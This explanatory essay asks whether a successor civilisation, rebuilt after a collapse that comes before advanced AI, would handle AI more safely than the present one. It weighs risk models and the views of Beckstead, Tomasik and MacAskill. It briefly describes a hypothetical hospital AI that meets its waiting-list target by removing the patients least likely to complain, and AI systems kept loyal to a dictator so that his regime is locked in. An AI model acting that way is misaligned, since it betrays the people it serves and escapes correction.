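# Civilisational collapse before advanced AI: would a successor civilisation handle it better?

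## The question and the ideas it depends on

A global disaster may end the present industrial civilisation before anyone builds advanced AI. If some people survive, their descendants may one day rebuild industry and then develop advanced AI themselves. Since at least 2013, people who write about the long-run future have disagreed over whether those descendants would handle advanced AI any better than people alive now.

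*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026) starts from a case like this. Two countries are racing to build AI, and the one that is behind starts a war out of fear. The war turns nuclear, soot dims the sun, harvests fail, and world population drops from today's roughly eight billion to below one billion.

In this scenario, chip-making then stops because it depends on suppliers in several countries, and the old data centres shut down one by one. Small states survive in New Zealand and southern South America, which OscarD lists among the regions likely to suffer least. Generations later, their descendants have rebuilt mines, power grids and finally chip plants, and around the year 2300 one of their laboratories is close to building a machine that can do a scientist's work. The people running that laboratory have their own laws and perhaps their own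 religion, and they know that an earlier civilisation reached about the same point.

The collapse could come from a pandemic instead of a war. *Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, a short question on an internet forum, describes a hypothetical pandemic that breaks up many nation-states and sets AI back by decades. Would the pandemic have saved humanity from a worse disaster, or only delayed that disaster by a century or so? If the survivors' descendants do get AI right, will they want anything that people today would recognise as good?

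### The terms

*Civilisational collapse* means the worldwide loss, for decades or longer, of industry, large states and most trade, with some people surviving. A *global catastrophe* is any event that kills a substantial share of humanity, whether or not collapse follows. The Black Death was a global catastrophe but not a collapse, because states and trade survived it. Nick Beckstead's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (GiveWell, 2015) gives estimates that it killed 30 to 60 per cent of Europe's population and 17 to 45 per cent of the world's.

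*Recovery* means a return to roughly today's level of technology, whatever the political system or values. A world with chip plants, vaccines and airliners would have recovered even if it were ruled by hereditary kings who kept slaves. Much of the disagreement is about whether democracy and today's values would return too. A *successor civilisation* is the technological society that the survivors' descendants build. The laboratory of 2300 belongs to one, but West Germany in 1960 did not, because it rebuilt with help from a world that had not collapsed.

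*Advanced AI* means AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work people do, including AI research. This includes a system that could run the research side of a drug company and then design its own replacement, but not a program that only plays chess. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence" for these systems and for stronger ones.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Suppose a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system removes the patients least likely to complain. The system is not aligned, because the hospital wanted to treat patients sooner. Staff can notice this mistake and put the names back, but the worry about advanced AI is that nobody could catch and reverse its mistakes. An *AI catastrophe* is a permanent loss of most of the future's value caused by advanced AI, whether through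 human extinction, loss of control or an entrenched tyranny.

*Lock-in* means fixing values or a regime so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Dictators have always died eventually, and their soldiers have sometimes refused to fire. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns of AI systems loyal to a single leader. A ruler with an army of such systems would not have to fear mutiny, and they might keep following his orders after he died. The essay also quotes a letter to James Madison in which Thomas Jefferson argued for the opposite of lock-in, with every constitution and law lapsing after 19 years. Lock-in matters here because it makes the timing of advanced AI important. In a comment on OscarD's post, a reader named Denkenberger pointed out that even temporarily worse values could get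 into an AI system and stay there permanently.

### Three meanings of "better"

"Handling AI better" can mean having a lower chance of an AI catastrophe. The *first-attempt risk*, p1, is the probability that the present civilisation suffers an AI catastrophe if it does not collapse. The *successor risk*, p2, is the probability that a successor civilisation suffers one, given that it has recovered. If p1 were 20 per cent and p2 were 10 per cent, the successor would handle AI better in this sense. Comparing p1 with p2 leaves out collapses that never lead to a successor, so the comparison also needs the *non-recovery risk*, x, the probability that a collapse ends in extinction or permanent stagnation.

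"Better" can also mean a better future, given that the catastrophe does not happen. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* calls avoiding catastrophe "Surviving" and the quality of the future if we survive "Flourishing". A successor might align its AI successfully and then use it to spread a cruel or narrow culture across the galaxy. Beckstead had this sort of outcome in mind when he wrote that a civilisation could colonise the stars and still fall far short of its potential. The philosopher William MacAskill suspects that a collapse's effect on the quality of the future matters at least as much as its effect on the odds of catastrophe. He also says he can't tell whether the effect on quality would be good or bad.

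Handling AI better can also mean treating the people alive when it arrives more fairly, which covers who loses their work, who gets the proceeds, and who has a say in whether to take the risk. Writers on the long-run future tend to say less about this. A successor could have low odds of catastrophe and still treat people badly. For example, it might have a very low p2 because it held AI back for eighty years by imprisoning its engineers.

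Even if a successor civilisation did well on all of these counts, the collapse would still have killed seven billion people, and the successor's success would not compensate them.

### Why long-term ethics raises the question

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, from best to worst: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between that war and extinction. But he believed the difference between the 99 per cent war and extinction was far bigger.

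He seems to have been right about most people. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which researchers asked 1,251 members of the British public about variations on the comparison. In the basic version, where the lesser catastrophe killed 80 per cent, fewer than a quarter said that the difference between that catastrophe and extinction was the greater one.

Parfit's reason is that the one per cent of humanity who survive the war can start again. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of preventing extinction, retells the story with a recovery that takes centuries, after which the species might flourish for billions of years. Extinction would rule out both the recovery and that future. On one estimate that Rendall cites, a war that killed everyone would be something like a million times worse than one that left one per cent alive.

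So nearly all the value in the 99 per cent case lies with the survivors' descendants, and it matters a great deal how they get on. Beckstead disputed the common assumption that they would get on about as well as anyone else. He was willing to grant that the far future outweighs other moral considerations, but he thought it much too confident to claim that humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction, with its long-run prospects relatively unchanged. He associated the two claims together with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and some members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

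Put in the terms above, and looking only at AI, the assumption is that x is close to zero and that p2 equals p1. Someone who thinks p2 is higher than p1 has to place the 99 per cent war nearer to extinction than Parfit did. Someone who thinks p2 is lower, and x small, arrives at the uncomfortable result that such a war could leave humanity's long-run prospects improved. (This is a claim about prospects. It gives nobody a reason to want the war, and the writers who take the possibility seriously tend to say so.)

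How much is at stake also depends on whether the danger ever passes. *High risk, low reward* makes the point with a simple model. Let each century of human existence have value v, and let each century carry the same probability r of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something equally final. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

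At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999 times as much. The future can therefore be as enormous as Parfit supposed only if the risk falls and stays low. The *time of perils* hypothesis, usually traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that risk is high for a few centuries while a species learns to live with its own technology, then drops and stays low if the species survives. The paper finds this poorly supported. Many who do accept it consider AI the largest peril. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, and the risk from AI at about one in ten. If Ord's picture is roughly right, a collapse before advanced AI would delay the most dangerous part of this period and change who has to get through it.

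Some philosophers don't accept Parfit's starting point. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a position on which human extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse. On this view, what matters is doing the best one can for each person who does or ever will exist. Someone who holds it need not care, for its own sake, whether a successor civilisation arises, but still has strong reason to care how such a civilisation would handle AI, because people would be living in it.

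### How the debate developed

An early treatment is Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, written in February 2013 and last updated in December 2017. Tomasik sets extinction aside and considers how lesser catastrophes would affect cooperation between the countries that might build AI. He calls the worst of them a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society develops. He lists several possible benefits but leans towards thinking that disruption would do more harm than good. He cares above all about reducing suffering, and this leads him to differ from the other writers on one point. In a note added in July 2015, he said that he no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks from sources other than AI, because he feared that a spacefaring humanity would spread suffering.

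In August 2015, Beckstead explained on the GiveWell blog why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, worked on disasters that might kill hundreds of millions as well as on those that might kill everyone. He had heard people suggest in conversation that a catastrophe could serve as a *warning shot*, leading the survivors to prepare for worse disasters, or could give society more time to mature before the dangerous technologies arrived. He didn't think these upsides outweighed the harm. In the comments, Sören Mindermann countered that the extra time might itself improve the people and institutions in charge.

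In a 2019 conference talk, Karim Jebari split the problem into two questions: how likely is civilisation to recover from a collapse, and how closely would a recovered civilisation resemble one that had never collapsed? *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) brought the talk to a wider audience. Most later work addressed the first question. Luisa Rodriguez wrote about the chances of extinction and of stagnation after a collapse, and MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that even very severe catastrophes, if anyone survived them, would probably not derail civilisation permanently.

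MacAskill has since described a way in which such catastrophes could matter as much for the long run as extinction does, which he calls Sisyphus risk. Humanity builds superintelligent AI and comes through safely, but a later disaster sets its technology back by a century or more, and its descendants have to face the whole problem again. His disaster happens after advanced AI is built, whereas the one at the start of this section happens before. This matters because in his case somebody has already shown that alignment can be done. But his calculation depends on the same comparison of p1 with p2, and he suspects that p2 is higher.

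In a post drafted in September 2025 and published on 29 March 2026, OscarD examines the reasons Beckstead and MacAskill gave for expecting worse values and weaker democracy after a collapse, and finds several of them shaky. OscarD concludes that people should be "quite unsure" whether a successor would be better or worse.

That leaves three positions. The first is that a successor civilisation would handle advanced AI better, because it would have had more time and would remember the disaster. The second is that it would do worse, because it would have poorer institutions and harsher values. The third is that its odds would be about the same, or at least that nobody has good grounds for saying which way they would move. People who hold these positions disagree about whether industry would come back at all, how long AI would be delayed, how much knowledge would reach the people who eventually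 build it, and whether disasters tend to leave better or worse institutions. They also disagree about p1, since it is much easier to imagine a successor doing better if the present civilisation is doing badly.

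## The case that a successor could do better

The view that a successor civilisation would handle advanced AI better turns up mostly in passing. Beckstead heard parts of it in conversation, other parts are scattered through comment threads, and several of its best points come from writers who list them as possible upsides and then decide against them. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

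1. If the present civilisation carries on, it will probably suffer an AI catastrophe.
2. A collapse would stop AI development and delay advanced AI for a long time, perhaps for centuries.
3. Enough people would survive for their descendants to rebuild an industrial society eventually.
4. By the time those descendants could build advanced AI, they would be better at handling it than people are now, either because institutions and moral attitudes had recovered faster than technology or because the disaster had taught them caution.

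In the comments under *Collapse Might Not Be Desirable*, a half-joking forum post, its pseudonymous author Dzoldzaya describes a test that many people, Dzoldzaya suspects, have applied in private. Under this test, collapse looks desirable to someone who cares mainly about the long-run future if existential risk this century is greater than the chance that humanity would fail to recover from a collapse, and if a later society would more likely than not reach modern technology better organised than ours.

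This test is too easy to pass. Suppose p1 is 20 per cent and x is 15 per cent, and suppose the successor is certain to be better organised, but only by enough to bring p2 down to 15 per cent. All the conditions hold. Yet after a collapse there is a 15 per cent chance that nobody recovers, and then a 15 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the remaining 85 per cent of cases. That comes to almost 28 per cent, against 20 per cent without the collapse. To break even, p2 would have to fall to about 6 per cent. If p1 were 80 per cent, on the other hand, a p2 of 76 per cent would be enough. So the argument mostly works for people who are already very pessimistic about the present. Everyone else needs a successor that is several times safer, or a recovery that is close to guaranteed. (MacAskill would grant something like the second. Even if only one person in a thousand survived, he puts the chance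 of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95 per cent.)

### Pessimism about this civilisation in particular

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can learn from most failures and try again, but that if they fail with superhuman intelligence, nobody will be left to learn. This is a reason to think the first premise matters more than any ordinary worry about a new technology. Yudkowsky was arguing for shutting down AI development, not for a collapse, but the argument for a successor starts from the same asymmetry, since a collapse could kill most of humanity and the survivors would still get another attempt.

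But the successor would also get only one attempt at alignment, and people would learn very little from a nuclear war or a pandemic about how a superintelligent machine behaves. If p1 is high because alignment is so hard that any civilisation would fail at it, then p2 is high for the same reason, and the collapse has only delayed the same outcome by some centuries. The first premise therefore has to be about this civilisation in particular. For example, its companies and governments may be racing, or AI may have arrived before its institutions were ready, and a different civilisation might avoid those problems.

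In the comments on Beckstead's GiveWell post, Mindermann wrote that some people assume social and institutional progress won't have gone far enough by the time AI arrives, and that they might see a catastrophe as "the only path to a positive outcome by buying more time". He called the assumption debatable, and Beckstead didn't make it. Beckstead's best guess in 2015, which he stressed was very uncertain, was that civilisation on its current path would be reasonably well prepared for the worst risks on the horizon, though less well than it could be. Given that view, he saw more room for a major disruption to raise the risk than to lower it, and he was uneasy about "rocking the boat".

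### What a delay would buy

The second premise looks secure for a true collapse, since nobody can train large AI systems without chip plants and a working power grid. It is much less secure for smaller disasters. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik attributes each nuclear weapons programme, from the Manhattan Project to Pakistan's, to international conflict. War brings public money, a willingness to take risks to be first, and a hostility that makes cooperation difficult. A catastrophe that frightened the great powers without destroying them might therefore bring advanced AI sooner. Dzoldzaya also worries that a disaster that killed too few people would just leave some governments angrier and more desperate to turn AI into a weapon. This is a problem for the argument, because recovery is least certain after the disasters that are most certain to delay AI.

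A delay would help only if institutions recovered before industry did. One of the upsides Beckstead had heard in conversation was that a catastrophe might set back industry a long way while setting back science and social progress by less. Humanity would then be a more mature civilisation when it reached advanced AI and other critical technologies, such as powerful genetic enhancement. Suppose the survivors needed 200 years to make modern chips again but only 80 to restore courts, elections, free argument and some habit of international cooperation. They would have 120 years to improve on today's institutions before anyone could build a dangerous AI system. If institutions took longer to recover than chipmaking, the survivors would reach AI with worse institutions than today's, however long the delay.

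*Collapse Might Not Be Desirable* suggests that institutions might come back first because "moral infrastructure" is more likely to stay intact than technology or global trade. This is plausible, since a chip plant depends on specialised suppliers in several countries, whereas the belief that slavery is wrong can last as long as some people hold it and teach it to their children. But Dzoldzaya also notes that survivors could hardly preserve this moral progress if they all lived in remote communities that had never shared in it.

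A successor might also do better because badly run societies may never develop advanced AI. Tomasik discusses the theory in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* (2012), which distinguishes "extractive" institutions, through which a small group exploits everyone else, from "inclusive" ones, which give many people a part in governing. On this theory, extractive institutions can produce growth only while an economy is far behind the technological frontier, so a society that reaches the frontier would tend to be inclusive. Simon Knutsson similarly suggested that survivors who recovered far enough to colonise space would have had to learn to cooperate instead of fighting endlessly, so they might be more moral or peaceful than people today.

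Tomasik replied that successors might have stopped the fighting through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to their own group that did not extend to outsiders. He also thought technology more inevitable than democracy, because military rivalry forces societies to keep up with each other's weapons and nothing comparable forces them to hold elections. He gave present-day China as an example of a technologically advanced country without democracy. Even if he is wrong, the present civilisation also reached the frontier, so it has passed the same filter. The filter might therefore explain why a successor would be no worse than people today, but it gives no reason to expect a better one.

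Beckstead's main objection to the hope for more preparation was that people can't do much to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives. They don't know what work it will require or which parts others will do anyway, and most of the preparation gets easier as the technology comes closer. If so, two centuries of farming and steam engines would contribute almost nothing to alignment research. He thought the character of the people and institutions that will eventually be in charge does matter, however far off the technology is, and a catastrophe puts that character at risk.

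Mindermann replied that the extra time could improve people and institutions too. He pointed to Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which documents a long decline in violence. In the best case, he wrote, humanity might spend another few hundred years rebuilding its infrastructure and making as much social progress as in the last few hundred, though he admitted this was fairly optimistic. Beckstead accepted that a delay would leave more time for improvement, but he did not see why a catastrophe should slow technology more than social progress, since it might well damage whatever had been driving both.

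Mindermann seems right that Beckstead's original objection missed something, since a delay could be useful even if nobody worked on alignment during it. But his answer assumes that the trend Pinker describes would resume after a collapse. Tomasik, who also draws on Pinker, is less sure that slower progress is wiser. Slower progress would leave more time to reflect on the risks of technology, but faster progress brings prosperity, which lets more people think about such questions, and better tools for monitoring what others are building. He concluded that the net effect was very unclear.

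### What the disaster might teach

The catastrophe might serve as a warning shot, making survivors more careful even if their institutions recovered no faster than their technology. Beckstead objected that people learn narrow lessons. Advocates of better pandemic defences often cite the 1918 influenza, but it did much less to make people wary of nuclear weapons, and he doubted that a deadlier pandemic would have done more. He also thought the harm from a catastrophe on this scale would be extremely large compared with the benefit of being more willing to prepare for a worse one of the same type.

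Mindermann replied that the 1918 pandemic was a poor example because it had not come from a failure of global coordination. A catastrophe caused by such a failure might "inoculate society against future coordination challenges", and AI looks like one of those challenges. Beckstead still expected the lesson to be narrow. He wrote that coordination failures had probably played a major part in many devastating wars, but those wars had not made countries much better at coordinating on climate change.

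If Beckstead is right about this, the type of disaster matters a great deal. Survivors of a natural pandemic would learn about pandemics, not about AI. But in OscarD's scenario, the war begins because one country fears losing the race to build AI. The narrow lesson of that war, that racing to build AI gets billions of people killed, is the one the successor would need. So Beckstead's objection is strong for most collapses, but not for the one that people worried about AI have most reason to think about. Even then, the successor would have to remember the lesson. The people running the laboratory of 2300 would be some ten generations removed from the war's survivors, and might know the war the way people today know the Thirty Years' War.

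Tomasik wondered whether catastrophic risks could bring rival countries together, with cooperation on climate change serving as an easier trial run for cooperation on AI. He drew on the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which researchers gave two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp problems that they could solve only by working together, and the hostility eased. He called the idea extremely speculative, and in general he found the opposite pattern more convincing, with wars usually leading to more wars. The study is also a poor match for a disaster that has already happened, because the boys cooperated while they still had a problem to solve, and a successor civilisation would need the habit of cooperation to last for centuries after the emergency.

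He also asked whether hardship might make people care more about suffering. Many of the people he knew who cared most about reducing it had been through severe trauma or depression, and it is easy to forget how bad suffering can be when life goes well. He mentioned the common claim that the First World War turned writers from utopias to dystopias. A culture that expected things to go wrong might well be slower to trust a new machine. But he also wrote in the same essay that people living in hard or fearful conditions have less energy to spare for the suffering of others. He was mainly concerned with whether future people would care about the suffering of powerless minds, including ones that run on computers, which has more to do with the quality of the future than with the odds of an AI catastrophe.

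### Knowing that someone was here before

A newer argument comes from a participant in the discussion of MacAskill's Sisyphus risk, who said that a successor civilisation would spend heavily on finding out what its predecessor knew. Historians would be fascinated, and investors would have an even stronger motive, because they could get rich by learning which technologies had paid off the first time and in what order. The successor would therefore know, long before it could build advanced AI, that an earlier civilisation had built it. The participant expected this knowledge to change the politics of AI radically and perhaps make the problem easier.

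People today have spent years arguing about whether advanced AI is possible at all, and governments have had to make policy while companies were already building it. A successor could have that argument a century before the technology arrived. Its states could agree on rules for chip plants before any existed, when there would be no chip industry to lobby against the rules.

Only part of the argument applies to a collapse that comes before advanced AI. MacAskill imagines a predecessor that built superintelligence and survived it. In this case, the successor would find records that end before superintelligence was built, left by people who thought they were getting close and who disagreed about the danger. The records would not show whether alignment can be done, but they might show that the AI race had ended in a war, which could be more useful to know.

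The same participant noted that this knowledge could also speed up AI development. Investors who could see the payoff from the start might fund AI sooner, and progress that already looks frighteningly fast today might be even faster. However, faster growth could also leave more for everyone and make people less inclined to treat politics as a fight over shares. Any old archives that were still readable would contain instructions as well as warnings, and a laboratory behind its rivals would have an obvious reason to prioritise the instructions.

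### Starting institutions afresh

Another participant in that discussion argued that survivors could learn from the record of earlier attempts as they rebuilt their institutions, free of the incentives that now keep the existing order in place. Today, two AI companies might both prefer to slow down, but each keeps going because the other would overtake it. Their investors have funded them to move fast, and their governments have planned around that speed. After a collapse, the companies and investors would be gone, so the founders of a new state could write the rules before anyone had a stake in breaking them.

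This is probably right about vested interests, but they are only part of the problem. Any two rivals have an incentive to race if each expects an advantage from building advanced AI first, and the rebuilt states would include rivals. A fresh start helps only if the new states set up some way to restrain each other before AI becomes valuable, and keep it working afterwards.

A collapse would not erase all existing institutions, which *Collapse Might Not Be Desirable* calls "sticky". It would also hit some countries much harder than others, and the governments that survived would have more relative power than before. It is hard to predict which ones those would be, and they might be democracies in the far south or a small elite with access to bunkers.

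Tomasik mentions two further ways a rebuilt world might be better governed. The first draws on the "resource curse", the disputed finding that countries rich in oil and minerals tend towards authoritarian rule. The present civilisation has used up much of what was easy to extract, so its successors might have less to fight over and end up more democratic. He notes that some studies suggest the causation runs the other way, with authoritarian governments extracting their resources faster, and that others find natural wealth to be a blessing. The second is a minority view that *more* authoritarian government would improve humanity's prospects, since it could enforce safeguards and would have fewer coordination problems. An authoritarian successor might have a lower p2 and still be a worse place to live.

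Some people go further and say that modern civilisation isn't worth restoring as it was. Beckstead had also heard people argue in conversation that so-called progress has damaged the environment, promoted inequality, worsened the treatment of animals and stamped out traditional cultures, so interrupting it might be good. He replied that progress had been good on balance, and that people could correct many of its faults with far less harm than a global catastrophe would cause. The complaint also has little to do with the odds of an AI catastrophe. It could matter for what a successor did with AI afterwards, but only if the successor rebuilt industry without rebuilding factory farms, and nobody in this debate has explained why it would.

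### Who accepts the conclusion

OscarD's laboratory of 2300 is about as favourable a case as any. The war was about AI, the regions that came through it best are mostly democratic today, and the staff know about their predecessors. People in that position would plausibly be more careful than people now. But these details all come from one kind of collapse, and an estimate of p2 has to average over the other kinds too.

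Hardly anyone who states these arguments accepts their conclusion. Beckstead and Tomasik both reached the opposite one, and Tomasik added that nobody should support catastrophes even if they improved the long-run future. Mindermann attributed the strongest version to others and agreed that a catastrophe would complicate matters in the many ways Beckstead had described. MacAskill mentions the warning shot, more cautious institutions and surviving knowledge of what went wrong as reasons the risk might be lower the second time, but he doesn't find them persuasive.

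When a reader of *Collapse Might Not Be Desirable* asked to see the pro-collapse posts it was arguing against, Dzoldzaya acknowledged that there were none, but called the idea an elephant in the room in many discussions of existential risk. Another reader guessed that if someone deliberately brought about a collapse, perhaps 5 worlds in 1,000 would turn out well. Dzoldzaya disputed that figure for worlds where a collapse had already happened and society was able to rebuild. Dzoldzaya thought the question became very interesting for someone who was as pessimistic about AI as Yudkowsky, was appalled by factory farming, and hoped that morality could advance without technology.

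In an older online exchange about nuclear war, one commenter unhappily suspected that such a war, or any other catastrophe short of extinction, would reduce existential risk overall, because people would have more time to think about the risk while they rebuilt. But they doubted that trying to start a nuclear war was a winning strategy, and worried that rebuilding might be very difficult without easily reached coal and oil. The reply, much like Beckstead, argued that detailed thinking about a distant technology may be nearly useless until somebody has a credible research programme, and that the war would probably harm humanity's ability to think clearly more than the extra time would help.

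## The case that a successor would probably do worse

Most arguments that a successor would do worse start from the idea that the present is unusually good. Compared with most of history, people today kill each other less often, tolerate more disagreement and have more say in how their countries are run. If this was partly luck, a civilisation starting again might not turn out as well.

### A fresh draw from history

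MacAskill's version of this argument relies on regression to the mean. Suppose the average mark on a test is 60, and each mark depends partly on what the pupil knows and partly on luck with the questions. A pupil who gets 90 probably knows a lot and probably also got lucky. Only her knowledge will carry over to another test on the same subject, so the best guess for her next mark is below 90. For the same reason, a pupil who got 30 should expect to improve.

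Now treat the present civilisation as one mark. Let m be the average risk of an AI catastrophe across all the ways an industrial civilisation might have turned out, and let k be the share of this civilisation's difference from the average that would carry over to a successor. The best guess for the successor's risk is then

p2 = m + k(p1 − m).

If m is 20 per cent and p1 is 5 per cent, a successor that inherited nothing distinctive (k = 0) would face a risk of 20 per cent. One that inherited half of what makes this civilisation safer (k = 0.5) would face 12.5 per cent. The difficulty of alignment is the same in every history, so it is included in m. The parameter k measures how many of today's particular laws, beliefs and habits would reach the successor.

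MacAskill thinks society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, so he expects the risk to be higher the second time. To illustrate, he supposes that AI poses a 5 per cent risk on the first attempt and a 20 per cent risk on the second, with a 10 per cent chance that some disaster after advanced AI makes a second attempt necessary. The second attempt then adds 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20, or about 2 per cent, which is about 40 per cent of the original risk. On the same figures, a collapse before advanced AI would quadruple the risk even if recovery were certain, because the survivors' descendants would face the 20 per cent risk instead of the 5 per cent one.

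MacAskill has a related worry about values, which he credits to Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on some other essays. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he writes that the world's current level of democracy seems fairly contingent, and higher than one should expect from "a reroll of history". He also expects culture after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open-minded about morality.

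In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik imagines ways history could have gone worse, such as Nazi Germany getting the atomic bomb first or the Confederacy winning the American Civil War. He guesses that the modern world would then have been fairly similar but somewhat worse, and he doubts that slavery would have lasted forever. He also grants that other events could have gone better.

But nobody knows what m is, because historians have only one industrial civilisation to estimate it from, whereas the pupil's teacher has marks for a whole class. Earlier societies don't help, because MacAskill's claim is about how democratic a society would be at today's level of technology, which neither imperial Rome nor Song China reached. If societies that reach the technological frontier tend to be inclusive, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies, the present may be close to average for a society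 this advanced.

People also judge their society by values that it taught them. Imagine that a theocracy had conquered the world in 1700 and then industrialised. Its scholars would notice that their age was unusually devout, and they would worry that a fresh start would produce fewer believers. They would probably be right. Nearly every society should expect a reroll to look worse by its own standards, so the fact that liberals today expect it too is weak evidence that anything special has happened. (A liberal doesn't have to stop valuing freedom because a theocrat would disagree. But then the worry is that a successor would be *different*, and it applies to any society at all.)

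MacAskill concedes that others have pushed back on the claim about democracy, that he doesn't feel the case for it is very strong, and that someone in his position might be biased towards it for obvious reasons.

The odds of an AI catastrophe are a fairer test than the quality of values, since the theocrat and the liberal would both count human extinction as a failure. But the argument then also needs the premise that liberal democracies handle AI more safely, and a free country can still be reckless. So the claim that today's world is unusually liberal and the claim that it is on track to handle AI unusually well need separate evidence. The 5 and 20 per cent figures depend on the claim about AI.

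Regression to the mean can also imply that a successor would do better. Someone who puts p1 at 80 per cent and m at 50 per cent should expect this, by the same reasoning that leads MacAskill to expect worse. He recognises this, and says a crucial question is whether society is doing unusually well or unusually poorly at handling the risk of an AI takeover. Until somebody answers that, the argument's conclusion about a successor depends on each person's opinion of how well present society is doing.

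### Breaking something that nobody understands

Beckstead's argument in his GiveWell post, which doesn't require estimating an average, begins with the last few centuries, when incomes rose rapidly and societies abolished slavery, spread democracy and began to treat women as equals. He knew of no other period with comparable progress and found no agreement on what had caused it.

The historian David Christian, who works on "big history", thought that some very general features of industrialisation, such as learning to use fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next. He argued that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific developed along similar paths at different speeds, despite having little contact with each other for much of history. He also warned that historians tend to be suspicious of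 such claims. The economic historian Joel Mokyr believed that the Industrial Revolution depended on a peculiar scientific culture in Europe, in which people valued experiment, questioned authority and wanted discoveries to be useful. He argued that without that culture, other countries would never have developed antibiotics, digital computers or nuclear reactors.

A collapse would mostly delay progress if Christian is right, but it might destroy something that arose only once if Mokyr is right. Beckstead didn't claim to know which of them is right, and he thought past disasters couldn't settle it. By the estimates he gives, the 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed at most 5 per cent of the world's people. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but there was no period of rapid progress yet for it to interrupt.

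Beckstead compares the situation to looking after a sapling with very little experience of saplings and no idea how they work. Cutting off 40 per cent of its branches might not kill it, but nobody could be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood. He guesses that civilisation would more likely than not recover fully from a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions, but he doesn't think anyone can safely assume this.

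Part of this argument is about x, not p2. A civilisation that never regains a working scientific culture will probably never build advanced AI, and so will never mishandle it. For p2 to be higher than p1, technology has to recover without social progress. Mokyr's theory might seem to rule this out, because a society that punished people for questioning authority would never build advanced AI.

But survivors wouldn't have to discover everything again. Beckstead distinguishes between creating innovations and using or spreading old ones, and a successor would have the textbooks of a civilisation that had already made most of the discoveries. It might use them to get back to near today's level of technology without the habits of mind that produced them. MacAskill has a similar worry, that survivors could inherit dangerous technologies without the safety culture that used to surround them. Authoritarian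 states can also do plenty of advanced science. Beckstead notes that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme.

Beckstead called the most worrying result "irrevocable technological mistakes". Engineers can replace a bad bridge, but there may be no way to replace a superintelligent AI with the wrong values. He thought choices about genetic enhancement and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) were also fraught enough that they should be made in the best possible circumstances. He contrasted AI created by "highly capable scientists in open societies" with AI developed by less capable and less thoughtful scientists, in a violent world, under the guidance of an authoritarian regime, and thought the risk of misaligned superintelligence would be significantly higher in the second case.

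"Less capable" is the weakest part of this description. A society that can run a chip plant has very good engineers, and by then it may have billions of people to recruit from. The violence and authoritarian rule matter more. A government that expects an attack will be tempted to skip tests, and a scientist who is afraid of the police may not report that an AI system is behaving oddly. Even successful alignment might not help, since a system that obeyed a dictator could lock in his regime.

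So p2 would probably be high in a world like the one Beckstead describes. But he compares a good version of the present with a bad version of the successor, and he shows only that the bad version is possible. His picture of the present also dates from 2015 and needs checking against how AI companies and governments have behaved since.

Arguing from ignorance has another problem. If nobody knows what made the last few centuries go well, nobody can rule out that a shock would make the next few go better. The sapling example is persuasive because everyone assumes the sapling is healthy and growing in the right direction. Someone who thought it was growing into a power line would worry much less about the branches. So Beckstead's argument, like MacAskill's, assumes that the present is going fairly well, even though it doesn't require knowing the average.

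### Disasters, wars and races

Tomasik worries more about what frightened governments would do than about losing the causes of progress. He argues that almost every type of disaster makes war more likely, and that war makes a reckless race for advanced AI more likely. He thinks governments would probably build AGI, or at least control whoever did, because no military would leave something so powerful alone. If two rivals each believed the other might build it first and take over the world, both would be tempted to use whatever crude system they could get to work. He suggests the resulting future might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 per cent worse than one in which countries cooperated and went slowly. That range is so wide that the estimate is mostly useful as a sign of which direction he expects the effect to go.

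Tomasik's main evidence comes from nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project needed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. He places the Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes in the Cold War. India's followed its conflict with China, Pakistan's followed the harsh terms imposed after its 1971 war with India, and Israel's grew out of conflict with its neighbours. The Second World War killed 2 to 4 per cent of the world's population on Beckstead's figures, yet the United States still found the money and people to invent the bomb during it, so a disaster on that scale need not stop a government from developing a technology it badly wants.

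Disasters on that scale are also much more likely than ones that would end industry everywhere. Tomasik quotes a 2008 survey in which the median respondent gave a 98 per cent chance of wars killing more than a million people, a 30 per cent chance of wars killing more than a billion, and a 4 per cent chance of wars causing extinction. One disaster can also lead to another. Colin Rust, commenting on Beckstead's GiveWell post, observed that crises tend to cluster, and that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War.

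The nuclear comparison has weaknesses, however. Tomasik's list contains only countries that tried to build the bomb. Many countries have fought wars without trying to build one, and in the twentieth century almost every country that could have built one had a serious enemy. So conflict may explain why governments wanted the bomb, but the list can't show how much faster the work goes when there is more conflict.

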